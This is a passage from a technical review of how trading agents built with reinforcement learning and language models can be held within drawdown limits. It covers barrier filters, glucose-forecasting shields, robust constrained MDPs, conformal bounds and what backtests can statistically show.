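A simpler run-time control, a circuit breaker, sells the agent's holdings when danger appears. *FinRL-DeepSeek Risk-First Architecture Structural Constraints for LLM-Driven Trading Agents* (2026) combines a circuit breaker with a filter that discards unreliable outputs from a language model that reads financial news, and a penalty for dangerous exposure during training. In a test on NASDAQ shares, maximum drawdown fell from 58.4 to 56.1 per cent, and returns rose.

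The result shows that being able to sell everything does not by itself limit drawdown. Selling stops further losses but does not recover earlier ones, so if the agent buys again and loses money, the new losses add to the same drawdown.

### When no order passes

BRaG's condition can rule out selling everything, even though that should be a safe last resort. The account that fell to 83.6 under a 15 per cent limit has a barrier of −1.4 points. The condition requires the predicted barrier to be at least 90 per cent of that, or −1.26, so the barrier must rise. Moving to cash would leave it at −1.4 and fail the condition. To pass, an account that cannot sell short would have to own a share with a positive forecast return. The forecast is positive only when the share's 20-day average return is larger than the standard deviation, which is unusual. If there were such a share, the filter could make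 the account buy it just after a breach.

Fees can leave the filter with no order it can allow, even before a breach. Suppose a sudden fall leaves a fully invested account at 85.5, just above its floor of 85. The cushion is 0.5, so the filter allows a predicted loss of at most 0.05, but selling everything at BRaG's fee of 0.1 per cent costs 0.086. Keeping the shares usually carries a larger predicted loss, so no order passes.

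BRaG also caps how many shares of each stock the agent can trade in a day, so a large account may be unable to sell as much as the condition requires. Zhang's system has a similar conflict, because it limits how much the trade can change from one step to the next.

Orra and colleagues do not explain what BRaG does on such days. Li, Huang and Tam loosen the volatility limit step by step until a solution appears or a stopping rule ends the search. They need to do this because their weights must sum to 1 across ten shares, with no option to hold cash, so even the least volatile mix may exceed the limit. Zhang adds slack variables, which measure how far a trade misses each constraint, and penalizes them heavily. Any slack triggers an alert, and if the solver fails, the system returns to a simpler strategy. These procedures keep the system running, but they suspend the guarantee when it is most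 likely to be needed.

For drawdown, a better fallback would be to permit any sale that reduces an existing holding, regardless of the barrier condition. The filter would then never stop the account from moving towards cash as fast as the market and the trading cap allow. This would not undo a breach or protect against a further fall before the sale is complete.

### Agents that press against the filter

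Zhang points out that a barrier filter can work with any policy without retraining it. The safety condition also holds for an agent trained without the filter, but the trades executed in the account may differ greatly from those the agent made in training.

Suppose such an agent always tries to be fully invested. With a forecast return of −2 per cent, BRaG's condition caps the holding at five times the cushion. Under a 15 per cent limit, an account of 100 at its peak can hold 75 in shares. If the shares fall by 10 per cent, the account drops to 92.5 and the holding to 67.5, but the cushion of 7.5 now permits only 37.5, so the filter sells 30. The fall would also raise the volatility estimate and force further sales. Because the agent's orders always exceed the cap, what it has learned about position size has no effect, and the account follows portfolio insurance with a multiple of 5. If the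 forecast were −0.5 per cent, the multiple would be 20.

Training with the filter on exposes an agent to these corrections, but the reward then doesn't discourage it from requesting too large a holding. If the filter permits a holding of 50, requests for 60, 80 and 95 all lead to the same trade and the same reward. Orra and colleagues address this by adding a penalty for repeated violations. They report no test of an agent that had the filter added only after training, so the benefit of training with it is unknown.

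BRaG's policy also lacks the information to predict the filter's decisions. It observes cash, holdings, prices and eight technical indicators for each share, but not the account's running maximum. Adding the drawdown to the policy's inputs would be easy and would let it reduce positions before the filter must.

Even an agent that sees its drawdown could learn to exploit the forecast, because the filter permits larger holdings in assets whose prices have moved little recently. An asset might earn a steady return but occasionally lose 30 per cent in a day. If the training data contain no such loss, the asset looks profitable and safe. In the example with an account of 95, a forecast of −0.5 per cent would permit the agent to put the whole account into it. A 30 per cent loss would then leave 66.5, a drawdown of 33.5 per cent when the limit is 15 per cent.

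## Trained constraints when the environment changes

Nobody can rerun a year of market history with one condition changed to check whether a trained constraint still holds, but this kind of test is possible in a simulator. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) ran one on simulated diabetes patients in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Insulin lowers blood glucose and food raises it, both with a delay. The goal is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and very low glucose is a more urgent danger than high glucose.

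### Eight algorithms on unseen patients

The simulator covers type 1 diabetes (the body makes no insulin) and type 2 diabetes (the body responds poorly to insulin), with or without an insulin pump. Patients differ in traits the policy cannot observe, such as insulin sensitivity and speed of absorption. At each step the policy takes as input recent glucose levels, the insulin still active in the body and past meals, then recommends a dose and a meal. Its reward and cost depend on where glucose is heading over the next two hours, and intervening too often adds a penalty.

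Kwon and colleagues compared eight algorithms for CMDPs. PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag and RCPO penalize cost in the training objective. CPO, FOCOPS, PCPO and CUP build the constraint into each policy update, and CRPO switches between increasing reward and reducing cost. The team trained each algorithm on one patient for each combination of diabetes type and age group, then ran the policies on nine other patients without retraining.

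| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient (%) | Time in range, new patients (%) | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3 | 75.2 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8 | 74.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
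| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

The paper gives more than 80 per cent of time in range and a risk index below 5 as examples of safety requirements. Seven algorithms met both on average for the training patient, but none did for the new patients. Time in range under those seven algorithms fell by 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points, or two to three hours a day. PCPO improved slightly, but this means little because it had never learned to control glucose.

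Results fell most on new patients for CUP, FOCOPS and CPO, the three algorithms that did best in training. The gap between the best and worst of the seven algorithms shrank from 6.6 points on the training patient to 3.6 on the new ones.

A policy trained on many patients might have coped better, but a trader also has only one market history to train on. The tests also ran for seven simulated days, compared with one in training, which may explain part of the fall. The table reports clinical outcomes, not the cost the algorithms had to limit, although Kwon and colleagues found that the risk index and the cost tend to rise together.

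### A shield that forecasts glucose

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield to the same policies. The shield pairs each of the policy's most probable doses with every possible meal and forecasts glucose for each pair. If a forecast drops below 80 mg/dL or rises too high, the shield lowers the probability that the policy chooses that pair. The forecasting model learns a set of typical glucose responses in advance, then finds the mix of them that best fits the patient's recent readings.

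The threshold of 80 is 10 above the true lower limit of 70 to allow for forecast errors. If the forecast overestimates glucose by at most 10 with probability 1 − α, an action that passes the check keeps glucose at 70 or above over the forecast period with at least that probability. Zhang's trading filter needs the same kind of margin, except that here it can fail with probability α.

The abstract reports gains of "13-14%" in time in range for strong algorithms. These are percentage points from one of the three settings, type 2 diabetes with a pump. In that setting, PPO-Lag's time in range rose from 78.80 to 92.95 per cent, or 3.4 more hours a day.

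| Algorithm | Gain, type 1 (points) | Gain, type 2 with pump (points) | Gain, type 2 without pump (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 8.1 | 14.2 | 4.5 |
| CPO | 4.7 | 13.5 | 5.2 |
| RCPO | 6.9 | 12.7 | 0.9 |
| CRPO | 7.8 | 8.0 | 11.8 |
| TRPO-Lag | 5.8 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| FOCOPS | 3.1 | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| CUP | −0.2 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| PCPO | −0.1 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

The average over all 24 cases is 5.6 points, still a real improvement for a method that needs no retraining. The paper reports an average of 6.1 points for type 1, but this appears to leave out the two algorithms that got slightly worse. Including them lowers the average to 4.5 points.

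The shield did little for PCPO because it can only choose among actions that the policy already favours. With policies like this, a simpler shield with fixed thresholds sometimes did better. But with competent policies, the fixed thresholds often made control worse than having no shield. A large corrective dose of insulin would push glucose too low, the rules would then require food, and glucose would swing back up.

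Even the forecasting shield made glucose more variable for type 2 patients without a pump under PPO-Lag, RCPO and TRPO-Lag, although time in range improved. Similarly, a trading account could spend more days within its drawdown limit but have a larger maximum drawdown because its value swings more widely.

Kwon and colleagues also switched off the forecast check between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small forecast errors there made the shield intervene too much, for example by repeatedly recommending food. The policy acts alone in that range, even though glucose below 70 is already too low. Below 60, a fixed rule blocks insulin and gives the patient carbohydrates. The probability guarantee therefore does not cover the states closest to danger. Elsewhere, the shield makes unsafe actions less likely but does not rule them out.

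The shield depends on recent readings that show signs of how the patient differs. Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate its forecasts. In trading, a crash after a calm month could cause the same problem.

### Training for the worst nearby environment

Robust training prepares the policy itself for environments that differ from the simulator. In a robust CMDP, the policy must keep within its budget in every environment *P* that lies within a stated distance ρ of the training environment $P_0$:

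$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}J_r(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}J_c(\pi,P)\le b,$$

$$\mathcal{P}=\bigl\{P:\;D\bigl(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P_0(\cdot\mid s,a)\bigr)\le\rho\ \text{ for every state } s \text{ and action } a\bigr\}.$$

*D* measures how far apart two probability distributions are. One common choice is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. The worst environment for reward need not be the worst for cost.

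A small daily distance can allow a large change over a year. If the training environment has a 0.1 per cent chance of a crash each day, a total variation distance of 0.4 percentage points allows that chance to rise to 0.5 per cent. Over 252 independent days, the probability of at least one crash rises from 22 to 72 per cent. The distance applies separately to each state and action, so the worst environment can have the higher crash probability every day. Researchers usually accept this pessimism because it makes the worst case much easier to calculate.

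Mukhopadhyay and colleagues apply this idea to peak cost. Their method chooses the policy that minimises the larger of two quantities,

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max\Bigl\{\frac{\text{worst-case lost reward}}{\beta},\;\;\text{worst-case peak cost}-b\Bigr\}.$$

Each update works on the larger quantity, so the method needs no multiplier and avoids the duality gap. To account for other environments, it adds ρ times the size of the estimating network's weights to its estimates of future cost and lost reward. This makes estimates that depend strongly on the state more pessimistic.

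If lost reward is between 0 and 1 per step, the best policy for this problem can exceed the limit by at most 1/(β(1 − γ)). A larger β makes this bound tighter. If the discount factor γ were 0.99, the values of β in the paper's two experiments would allow an excess of up to 4 over a limit of 2 in one, and up to 0.003 over a limit of 0.1 in the other.

In the experiment with the looser bound, a cart has to balance a pole without straying too far from the centre. The robust policy trained on random changes in gravity with a standard deviation of 0.5 and was tested at 2.0. Its peak cost was zero, while a policy from ordinary Lagrangian training exceeded the limit. This is encouraging, but much of the safety benefit may come from the new objective rather than from robust training, because a policy that used the objective without any gravity changes in training also stayed within the limit.

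The other experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The robust policy again stayed within its limit, but the changes in gravity were milder in the test than in training. In addition, the constraint applied to the force that the policy commands. That force is known before the robot moves, so the constraint resembles a cap on holdings more than a drawdown limit.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, also do without a multiplier. In each round, their method estimates the policy's worst-case reward and constraint values, then does one of three things:

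- If a constraint is violated by more than a tolerance, it updates the policy to repair that constraint.
- If the constraints hold but the reward is below the best so far, it updates the policy to raise the reward.
- If the policy passes both checks, it saves the policy and raises the reward target.

It saves policies during training and returns the best one at the end, because switching between reward and safety can make the policy swing back and forth near the limit.

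Ma and colleagues prove that a robust CMDP can have a duality gap even when cost is an ordinary sum. No policy in their numerical example can meet the threshold they set, but the formulas still give a gap at attainable thresholds. At a threshold of 0.1, for example, the best allowed policy earns 1.727, while the dual value is 1.755.

In their convergence theorem, longer training reduces the loss of reward and the permitted violation, but only down to a level proportional to *c*, the largest total variation distance between any two environments in the set. A trader who protects against a wider range of markets therefore gets a looser guarantee in all of them. The first version of the paper left this term out, and the team added it after a public discussion exposed an error in the proof.

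In a small grid world, the policy trained on a floor where every move succeeded and was tested on a slippery one. The robust method chose a longer path away from the hazards, while the non-robust one took the shortest path. In a second test, a car had to climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit. When gravity rose by 20 per cent, the robust policy broke the limit much less often. On HalfCheetah, the method earned more reward than a robust Lagrangian method while staying within an energy limit.

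Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, keep the multiplier and train an opponent alongside the policy. The opponent changes the environment, within the permitted set, to harm the policy's performance as much as possible. Their theory requires some slack in the budget in every environment in the set, and a budget of zero breaches has none.

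With total variation as the distance, any positive ρ allows environments in which shares can become worthless overnight with some small probability. A hard drawdown limit has to hold in those environments too, so long positions can be no larger than the cushion, as in the rule of De Franco and colleagues. A trader who wants larger positions has to rule out some returns altogether, and so must again assume a worst return.

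### Estimating hidden parameters during use

Robust training has to allow for every environment in the set at once. An adaptive shield tries to find out which one it is in. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, tested such a shield on simulated robots whose mass, friction, damping, inertia and gravity changed between episodes. Its forecast of the next state is a weighted sum of functions that it learned in advance,

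$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_i b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t).$$

The functions $g_i$ stay fixed, and the shield refits the weights $b_i$ to recent movements as the robot runs. The policy also receives these weights as inputs. When the robot is close to a hazard, the shield samples several actions from the policy, forecasts the result of each, and subtracts a safety margin from the forecast distance to the hazard. It picks at random from the best of the actions that still look safe. If none of them look safe, it takes the least dangerous one.

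Conformal prediction sets the margin from the size of past forecast errors. In its basic form, with 250 past errors and a permitted failure rate of 2 per cent, the margin is the fifth-largest error, so one exceptional error, however large, has little effect on it. The team uses an adaptive version, which also adjusts to how often recent errors have exceeded the margin. In a market, the margin would react late, as BRaG's forecast does.

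The theorem limits how often violations happen on average over a long run. If errors exceed the margin with probability at most δ, and a safe action is always available, violations occur in at most a fraction δ of steps. With δ at 2 per cent, an account could be in breach on about five trading days a year, and the theorem would not limit the size of the drawdown.

During training, each hidden parameter was between 0.3 and 1.7. Test values ranged from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and the test environments had more obstacles. The full system, which also penalised risky actions in training, had few violations and kept high rewards across four tasks. Although six rival methods received the true hidden parameters, which the shield had to estimate, CPO and Sauté RL kept violations low only by giving up reward, and the other four were erratic. Estimation was easier for the robots than it would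 be for a trader, because the parameters stayed fixed within an episode and every movement gave information about them. In a market, the losses that reveal a crisis may themselves break the drawdown limit.

### How far a tail average can move

Suppose an investor limits the average of the worst losses and wants to know how wrong the figure could be if the distribution of returns changes. Wasserstein distance measures such a change as the smallest average amount by which one would have to move outcomes to turn one distribution into the other. Alzahrani gives the bound

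$$\bigl|\mathrm{CVaR}_{\text{new}}-\mathrm{CVaR}_{\text{old}}\bigr|\le\frac{K\rho}{\tau},$$

where τ is the tail share and *K* is the most that the loss can change when returns change by one unit. *Shift-Aware Gaussian-Supremum Validation for Wasserstein-DRO CVaR Portfolios* (2025) derives the upper side of this bound for portfolios with fixed weights, and *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* shows that the worst case reaches it exactly.

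For an account fully invested in one asset, *K* is 1. If the distance is 0.2 percentage points, the average daily loss on the worst 5 per cent of days can rise by up to 0.2/0.05 = 4 points, for example from 3 to 7 per cent. This happens if each of those days becomes 4 points worse and the other days stay the same. For the worst 1 per cent of days, the average can rise by up to 20 points.

The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) describes the general pattern, in which the worst case moves a small share of the probability a long way. The bound grows without limit as the tail share approaches zero, so it gives no protection for a maximum, which a hard limit controls.

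The amplification is clearer in drawdowns over a year. If one year in twenty contains an additional fall of 50 percentage points, the average daily return drops by only about 0.01 points. But if those years are already among the worst 5 per cent, and returns add up without compounding, the fall can raise their average maximum drawdown by 50 points.

These figures assume fixed holdings. A learned policy changes its trades in response to prices, so a small difference in returns one day could lead to a very different position the next. *K* could then be much larger than 1, and if the policy switches abruptly between positions, *K* may not be finite.

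### From simulated patients to markets

In these tests, researchers could choose a plausible range for insulin sensitivity or gravity, but nobody has a comparable range for next year's returns. The choice strongly affects how much an investor can hold. Suppose a fully invested account loses an average of 3 per cent on the worst 5 per cent of days, and the limit on that average is 5 per cent. Allowing for a distance of 0.2 points raises the worst-case average to 7 per cent, so the investor can hold 71 per cent of the account in the asset. A distance of 0.5 points raises it to 13 per cent and cuts the holding to 38 per cent.

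Past data can show how far apart earlier periods were, but they don't limit how large the next change can be. The crash of October 1987, for example, was far larger than any earlier daily fall. The distance is therefore an assumption, like Hsieh's worst return. It has one advantage for limits on averages or probabilities, which is that it allows for crashes becoming more frequent as well as larger.

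Market tests of robust training are harder to find than tests on robots. Alzahrani's portfolio method comes close because it adapts its simulated returns to the current market state, though it does not train against a worst case. Removing the adaptation raised its maximum drawdown from 9.3 to 11.3 per cent. Alzahrani suggests that the tail bound helps explain why the method held up, but does not estimate how much the test years differed from the training years. Alzahrani leaves distributionally robust optimisation to future work.

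A patient's metabolism also does not depend on how other patients take their insulin, whereas crowded selling makes a market's worst return depend partly on traders' policies. A robust CMDP keeps the same set of possible environments whatever policy the trader chooses, so a set chosen before those policies were in use may not include that return.

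## How much market history can show that a limit holds

Suppose a policy has traded for *n* independent years without breaching its drawdown limit. If its true breach probability is *p* a year, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Independent years without a breach | Upper bound on yearly breach probability |
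|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Thirty years without a breach are therefore consistent with a breach probability of up to 9.5 per cent a year, and it takes 299 such years to show that the probability is below 1 per cent. If there is a single breach, the thirty-year bound rises to 14.9 per cent, and showing a probability below 1 per cent takes 473 years. Unsafe policies often have clean records too. A policy that breaches its limit in one year out of twenty on average has a 60 per cent chance of going ten years without a breach.

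This count doesn't measure how close the account came to its limit. Under a 15 per cent limit, a policy whose worst drawdown in thirty years was 4 per cent looks safer than one that reached 14 per cent. But using that information requires a model of how likely large drawdowns are, including sizes not yet observed.

### Data that add no years

Thirty years of daily prices contain more than 7,000 overlapping one-year windows, but these aren't independent, since the same crash appears in about 250 of them. Cutting the record into shorter periods doesn't help either. If there are 360 months without a breach, the upper bound on the probability of a breach is 0.83 per cent a month, which compounds to the same 9.5 per cent over twelve months as before.

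Testing a policy in many markets adds less than it seems to. If yearly breaches in *m* markets have a correlation of ρ with one another, the markets carry about as much information on the average breach rate as

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 30 markets and a correlation of 0.3 this is 3.1, so ten years of data count as about 31 years, not 300. Running many accounts has the same problem. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, describe 3,454 active accounts run by copies of one language model, which traded crypto tokens for 21 days. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of them bought the same token within an hour.

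Simulated years are evidence only about the simulator, which may not match the market. The asset manager Janus Henderson compared simulated drawdowns of the S&P 500 with real ones over one-year periods. The two were broadly similar, but large drawdowns, the ones that matter for a drawdown limit, were more common in the real index than in the simulation, and small ones were less common.

### Backtests and what followed

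*All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared backtests with later results for 888 trading algorithms, each with at least six months of data from after its development. The algorithms came from Quantopian, a now-closed online platform where members of the public wrote and backtested them. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5 per cent of the variation in later performance. Backtest volatility and maximum drawdown had significant predictive value, as did features of portfolio construction, such as hedging. A machine-learning model that combined many backtest features explained 17 per cent of the variation among algorithms not used to train it.

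So past drawdowns do contain information. Yan and Riley (2022), in *Maximum Drawdown as Predictor of Mutual Fund Performance and Flows*, likewise found that the maximum drawdowns of mutual funds persist. But a measure that ranks strategies well can still be a poor guide to whether any of them will keep its drawdown within 15 per cent. The Quantopian algorithms also traded through much the same months, so they provided far fewer than 888 independent tests.

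Liu (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, using 1,726 rule-based strategies that ten financial institutions sold to professional investors between 2009 and 2025. Liu works for the asset manager that supplied the data. With returns scaled to 10 per cent volatility, the average fell from 4.1 per cent in the year before launch to 1.0 per cent in the year after. Risk changed much less. Volatility was higher after launch for 49 per cent of strategies, about what chance would produce, and maximum drawdown was larger for 54 per cent.

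The second figure is only weak evidence of deterioration, but it shows that limits set from recent experience are often breached. If an investor had set each strategy's drawdown limit at its maximum drawdown in the year before launch, 54 per cent of the strategies would have breached their limits within a year. About half would have done so even if nothing had changed, because either of two similar years is equally likely to have the larger drawdown.

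Liu attributes much of the fall in returns to when strategies were launched. Returns fell most, by roughly 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points, for strategies launched after an unusually good year for their type, and improved slightly for those launched after the weakest years. The sample leaves out strategies that institutions tested but never launched, so the typical backtest is probably less reliable than these figures suggest.

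### Traders built on language models

Language models add another difficulty, because their training data may cover the years used to test them. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) asked one model how individual shares had moved in 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, compared with 0.25 for moves after its training data ended. Only the period after that date is clearly out of sample, and *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) points out that this period shrinks with every new model.

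Live tests avoid the problem but are short. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran agents based on 21 models for 50 trading days, and *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports drawdowns for August and September 2025. Fifty trading days are about a fifth of a trading year, and by the formula above, even a full year without a breach would not rule out a yearly breach probability as high as 95 per cent. Every agent in a live test trades through the same days, so adding agents does not lengthen the record.

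In *StockBench* (2025), which covers four months after the models' training data ended, every agent had a smaller maximum drawdown than buy-and-hold. The best agents had drawdowns of 11 to 14 per cent, compared with 15.2 per cent for buy-and-hold. Keeping a fifth of the buy-and-hold account in cash would have cut its drawdown to about 12 per cent without any skill, so these results don't establish the paper's conclusion that the agents can manage downside risk.

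Wang's results suggest that holding cash often explains the smaller losses. The study covers 91 runs of six models in 2020, 2022 and most of 2026. In 2022, when US shares fell by 18.6 per cent, all six models lost less than the market on average, but they had only 44 per cent of their money in shares. In 2020 they held 69 per cent in shares at the market's peak, 14 per cent at its low and 42 per cent at the end of June, after most of the rebound. They sold low and missed the recovery, the same pattern that made Hsieh's cushion rule expensive.

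The 91 runs still cover only three stretches of market history. Returns from two runs of the same model with different random seeds differed by 5.2 percentage points on average, so repeated runs are needed to measure an agent's own randomness, but they do not show how it would behave in a fourth period. Even if every run had stayed within some drawdown limit, three years without a breach would be consistent with a breach probability of up to 63 per cent a year.

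Paired runs support a narrower comparison because both runs in a pair trade the same period. Wang told one model to hold at least 30 per cent in cash when the market looked uncertain or weak. In six pairs, the instruction lowered the model's stock allocation by an average of 30.3 percentage points and its maximum drawdown by 9.4 points. It evidently worked in those periods, though it set no drawdown limit.

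Barton and colleagues also studied a second group of agents, which traded crypto futures from June 2026, mostly with simulated money at live prices. Their typical leverage was five to one in both calm and volatile markets, and the share of positions that ended in forced liquidation rose from 0.7 per cent in the calmest conditions to 4.3 per cent in the most volatile. The team told agents to calculate how far the price could move before liquidation, but this instruction also failed. Agents that stated the distance did not take smaller positions, and 5.8 per cent of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2 per cent for the others. Barton and colleagues conclude that the control has to act on the order itself, as a shield does.

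### Choosing the best of many backtests

All of this assumes that nobody chose the policy because of its clean record. Suppose a firm tests 100 strategies, each of which breaches its limit in 40 per cent of years. Over five years, about eight will have no breach, by luck. Whichever of the eight the firm picks will still have a 40 per cent chance of a breach next year.

The upper bound can allow for this. If *N* strategies all have a yearly breach probability of *p*, the chance that at least one has a clean record is at most *N*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that to 5 per cent gives

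$$p_{\max}=1-\left(\frac{0.05}{N}\right)^{1/n}.$$

For the best of 100 strategies, thirty years without a breach are consistent with a breach probability of up to 22.4 per cent, and showing that the probability is below 1 per cent takes 757 years without a breach. The firm has to know *N*, the number of strategies it tried, including discarded network designs and settings. According to *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014), analysts rarely report how many versions they tried, although trying a fairly small number is enough to produce an excellent backtest. This fits the Quantopian data, in which the more often users had backtested an algorithm, the further its later results fell short of the backtest.

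Choosing by Sharpe ratio also favours lucky drawdowns, because a strategy that happened to avoid large losses will have both a high Sharpe ratio and a small maximum drawdown. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction for the Sharpe ratio. It compares the winner with the best result that luck alone should produce among *N* trials,

$$S_0=s\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1N\right)+\gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right],$$

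where *s* is the standard deviation of the trials' Sharpe ratios, γ is about 0.577 and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For 100 trials the bracket is 2.53. Four years of data on worthless strategies produce Sharpe ratios with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the best of 100 should reach about 1.27. The deflated Sharpe ratio is the estimated probability that the winner's true Sharpe ratio exceeds this threshold, given the length of the record and the shape of its returns.

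Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, applied the correction to a language model's search for trading strategies. After 102 recorded trials on data from 2017 to 2021, the best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, against a threshold of 1.21. Its deflated score was 0.86, below the 0.95 that Gencay required. From 2022 to 2025, its Sharpe ratio was 0.18.

The correction cannot detect a strategy that uses future data. Gencay deliberately included one that used the next day's return, and it passed with a perfect score. The correction also doesn't make up for a short record. Gencay estimates that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of later data before its returns are clearly distinguishable from zero.

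### The drawdown that a Sharpe ratio implies

A trader can get more out of a short record by assuming a model of returns. The simplest is Brownian motion, in which the logarithm of the account value drifts upwards at a constant rate and fluctuates with constant volatility σ. Let *S* be the yearly drift divided by σ, which is roughly the Sharpe ratio. For a long horizon of *T* years, the expected maximum drawdown, measured in logarithms, is approximately

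$$\mathbb{E}[D_T]\approx\frac{\sigma}{2S}\left[\ln(2S^2T)+0.577\right],$$

and the percentage drawdown is $1-e^{-D_T}$. *On the Maximum Drawdown of a Brownian Motion* (2004) derived the exact distribution as an infinite series, along with a numerical version of this approximation. Bermin and Holm (2025), in *Limiting Distribution of the Maximum Drawdown for Brownian Motion with Positive Drift*, later identified the constant and proved what shape the distribution takes over long horizons.

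The table uses the exact distribution for an account with 10 per cent volatility over ten years.

| True Sharpe ratio | Average maximum drawdown | Probability of a drawdown above 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 14% | 5% |
| 1.0 | 17% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 55% |
| 0 | 32% | 89% |

The approximation gives 14, 16 and 20 per cent for the first three rows, so it is somewhat low when the Sharpe ratio is small and the horizon is short.

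Overestimating the Sharpe ratio affects the estimated chance of a breach much more than the estimated average maximum drawdown. *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025) describes halving a backtest's result as a common rule of thumb. If a trader expects a Sharpe ratio of 1 and gets 0.5, the average maximum drawdown rises by only five percentage points, but the chance of breaching a 20 per cent limit rises from one in five to more than one in two. The trader would have to cut volatility from 10 to about 7 per cent to bring that chance back to one in five. For Gencay's strategy, run at 10 per cent volatility, the chance of a breach would be about 3 per cent at the Sharpe ratio in the search data and 80 per cent at the Sharpe ratio in the later data. *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?* notes that managers and investors tend to underestimate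 how deep and long drawdowns can be at a given Sharpe ratio.

Drawdowns also grow with the horizon. Bermin and Holm model an asset much like the S&P 500, with a drift of 10 per cent and volatility of 20 per cent. It has a 10 per cent chance of a drawdown greater than 52 per cent over ten years, and the same chance of one greater than 70 per cent over a hundred. In this model, an account that keeps its volatility constant will eventually breach any limit, however high its Sharpe ratio. To stay within a limit permanently, it must cut its positions as its drawdown approaches that limit.

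These figures are probably too low for real markets, because the model has no price jumps and no clusters of volatile days. *Drawdowns* (van Hemert, Ganz and colleagues, 2020) calculates how the chance of reaching a given drawdown depends on such properties of returns.

### Risk bounds that adjust to errors

A trader can apply conformal prediction, the method that sets the safety margin in the robot shield, to yearly drawdowns without a model of returns. If past and future years are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to occur in any order, the year after *n* past years has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of being the worst so far. A limit set at the largest of thirty yearly drawdowns would then have a 3.2 per cent chance of being breached the next year. This probability is an average over all possible histories, so it can be lower than the 9.5 per cent bound, which has to hold with 95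 per cent confidence. Reducing the average to 1 per cent requires 99 years of data, and the result no longer applies if the market changes, because the years are then not exchangeable.

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drops exchangeability. Suppose a trader wants a bound on tomorrow's loss that fails on a share δ of days. Each day the method sets the bound from past losses using a working error level δₜ, and then updates that level:

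$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\eta\,(\delta-e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the loss exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. An error lowers the working level, which makes the next bound wider. A day without an error raises it slightly.

The guarantee takes two steps to prove. If the working level falls below zero, the method makes the bound infinite, so no error can happen and the level rises again. If it goes above one, an error is certain and the level falls. The level therefore always stays between −η and 1 + η. Adding up the updates over *T* days and dividing by η*T* then gives, for a starting level between zero and one,

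$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t-\delta\right|=\frac{|\delta_{T+1}-\delta_1|}{\eta T}\le\frac{1+\eta}{\eta T}.$$

The proof requires no assumptions about returns. Even if they shift, cluster or follow the worst possible sequence, the share of days with errors still approaches δ.

The method achieves the right error rate because long spells of extreme caution make up for each error. With a target of 1 per cent and a step size of 0.05, a single error lowers the working level from 0.01 to −0.0395. Each day without an error adds 0.0005, so the bound is infinite for the next 79 trading days. During that time, a trader who follows the bound has to plan for losing the whole position, which under the cushion rule means holding no more than the cushion in shares and making no short sales.

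This guarantee has three gaps when applied to a drawdown limit. First, it takes effect slowly. With the same step size, the error rate over 252 days can be 8.3 percentage points above the target, for a total of about 23 days of errors in a year. Second, like the robot shield's guarantee, it does not limit the size of an error. Third, it allows errors to fall on days when the account's whole cushion is at risk, and an error on one such day is enough to breach the limit.

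Later versions narrow the first gap. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds the error rate over shorter periods without needing to know the size of the shift, but extending this to the chance of an error on a given day requires that chance to vary smoothly with the working level. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) revises past prediction errors so that the bounds respond sooner. It does not change the update rule, so its long-run guarantee is the same.

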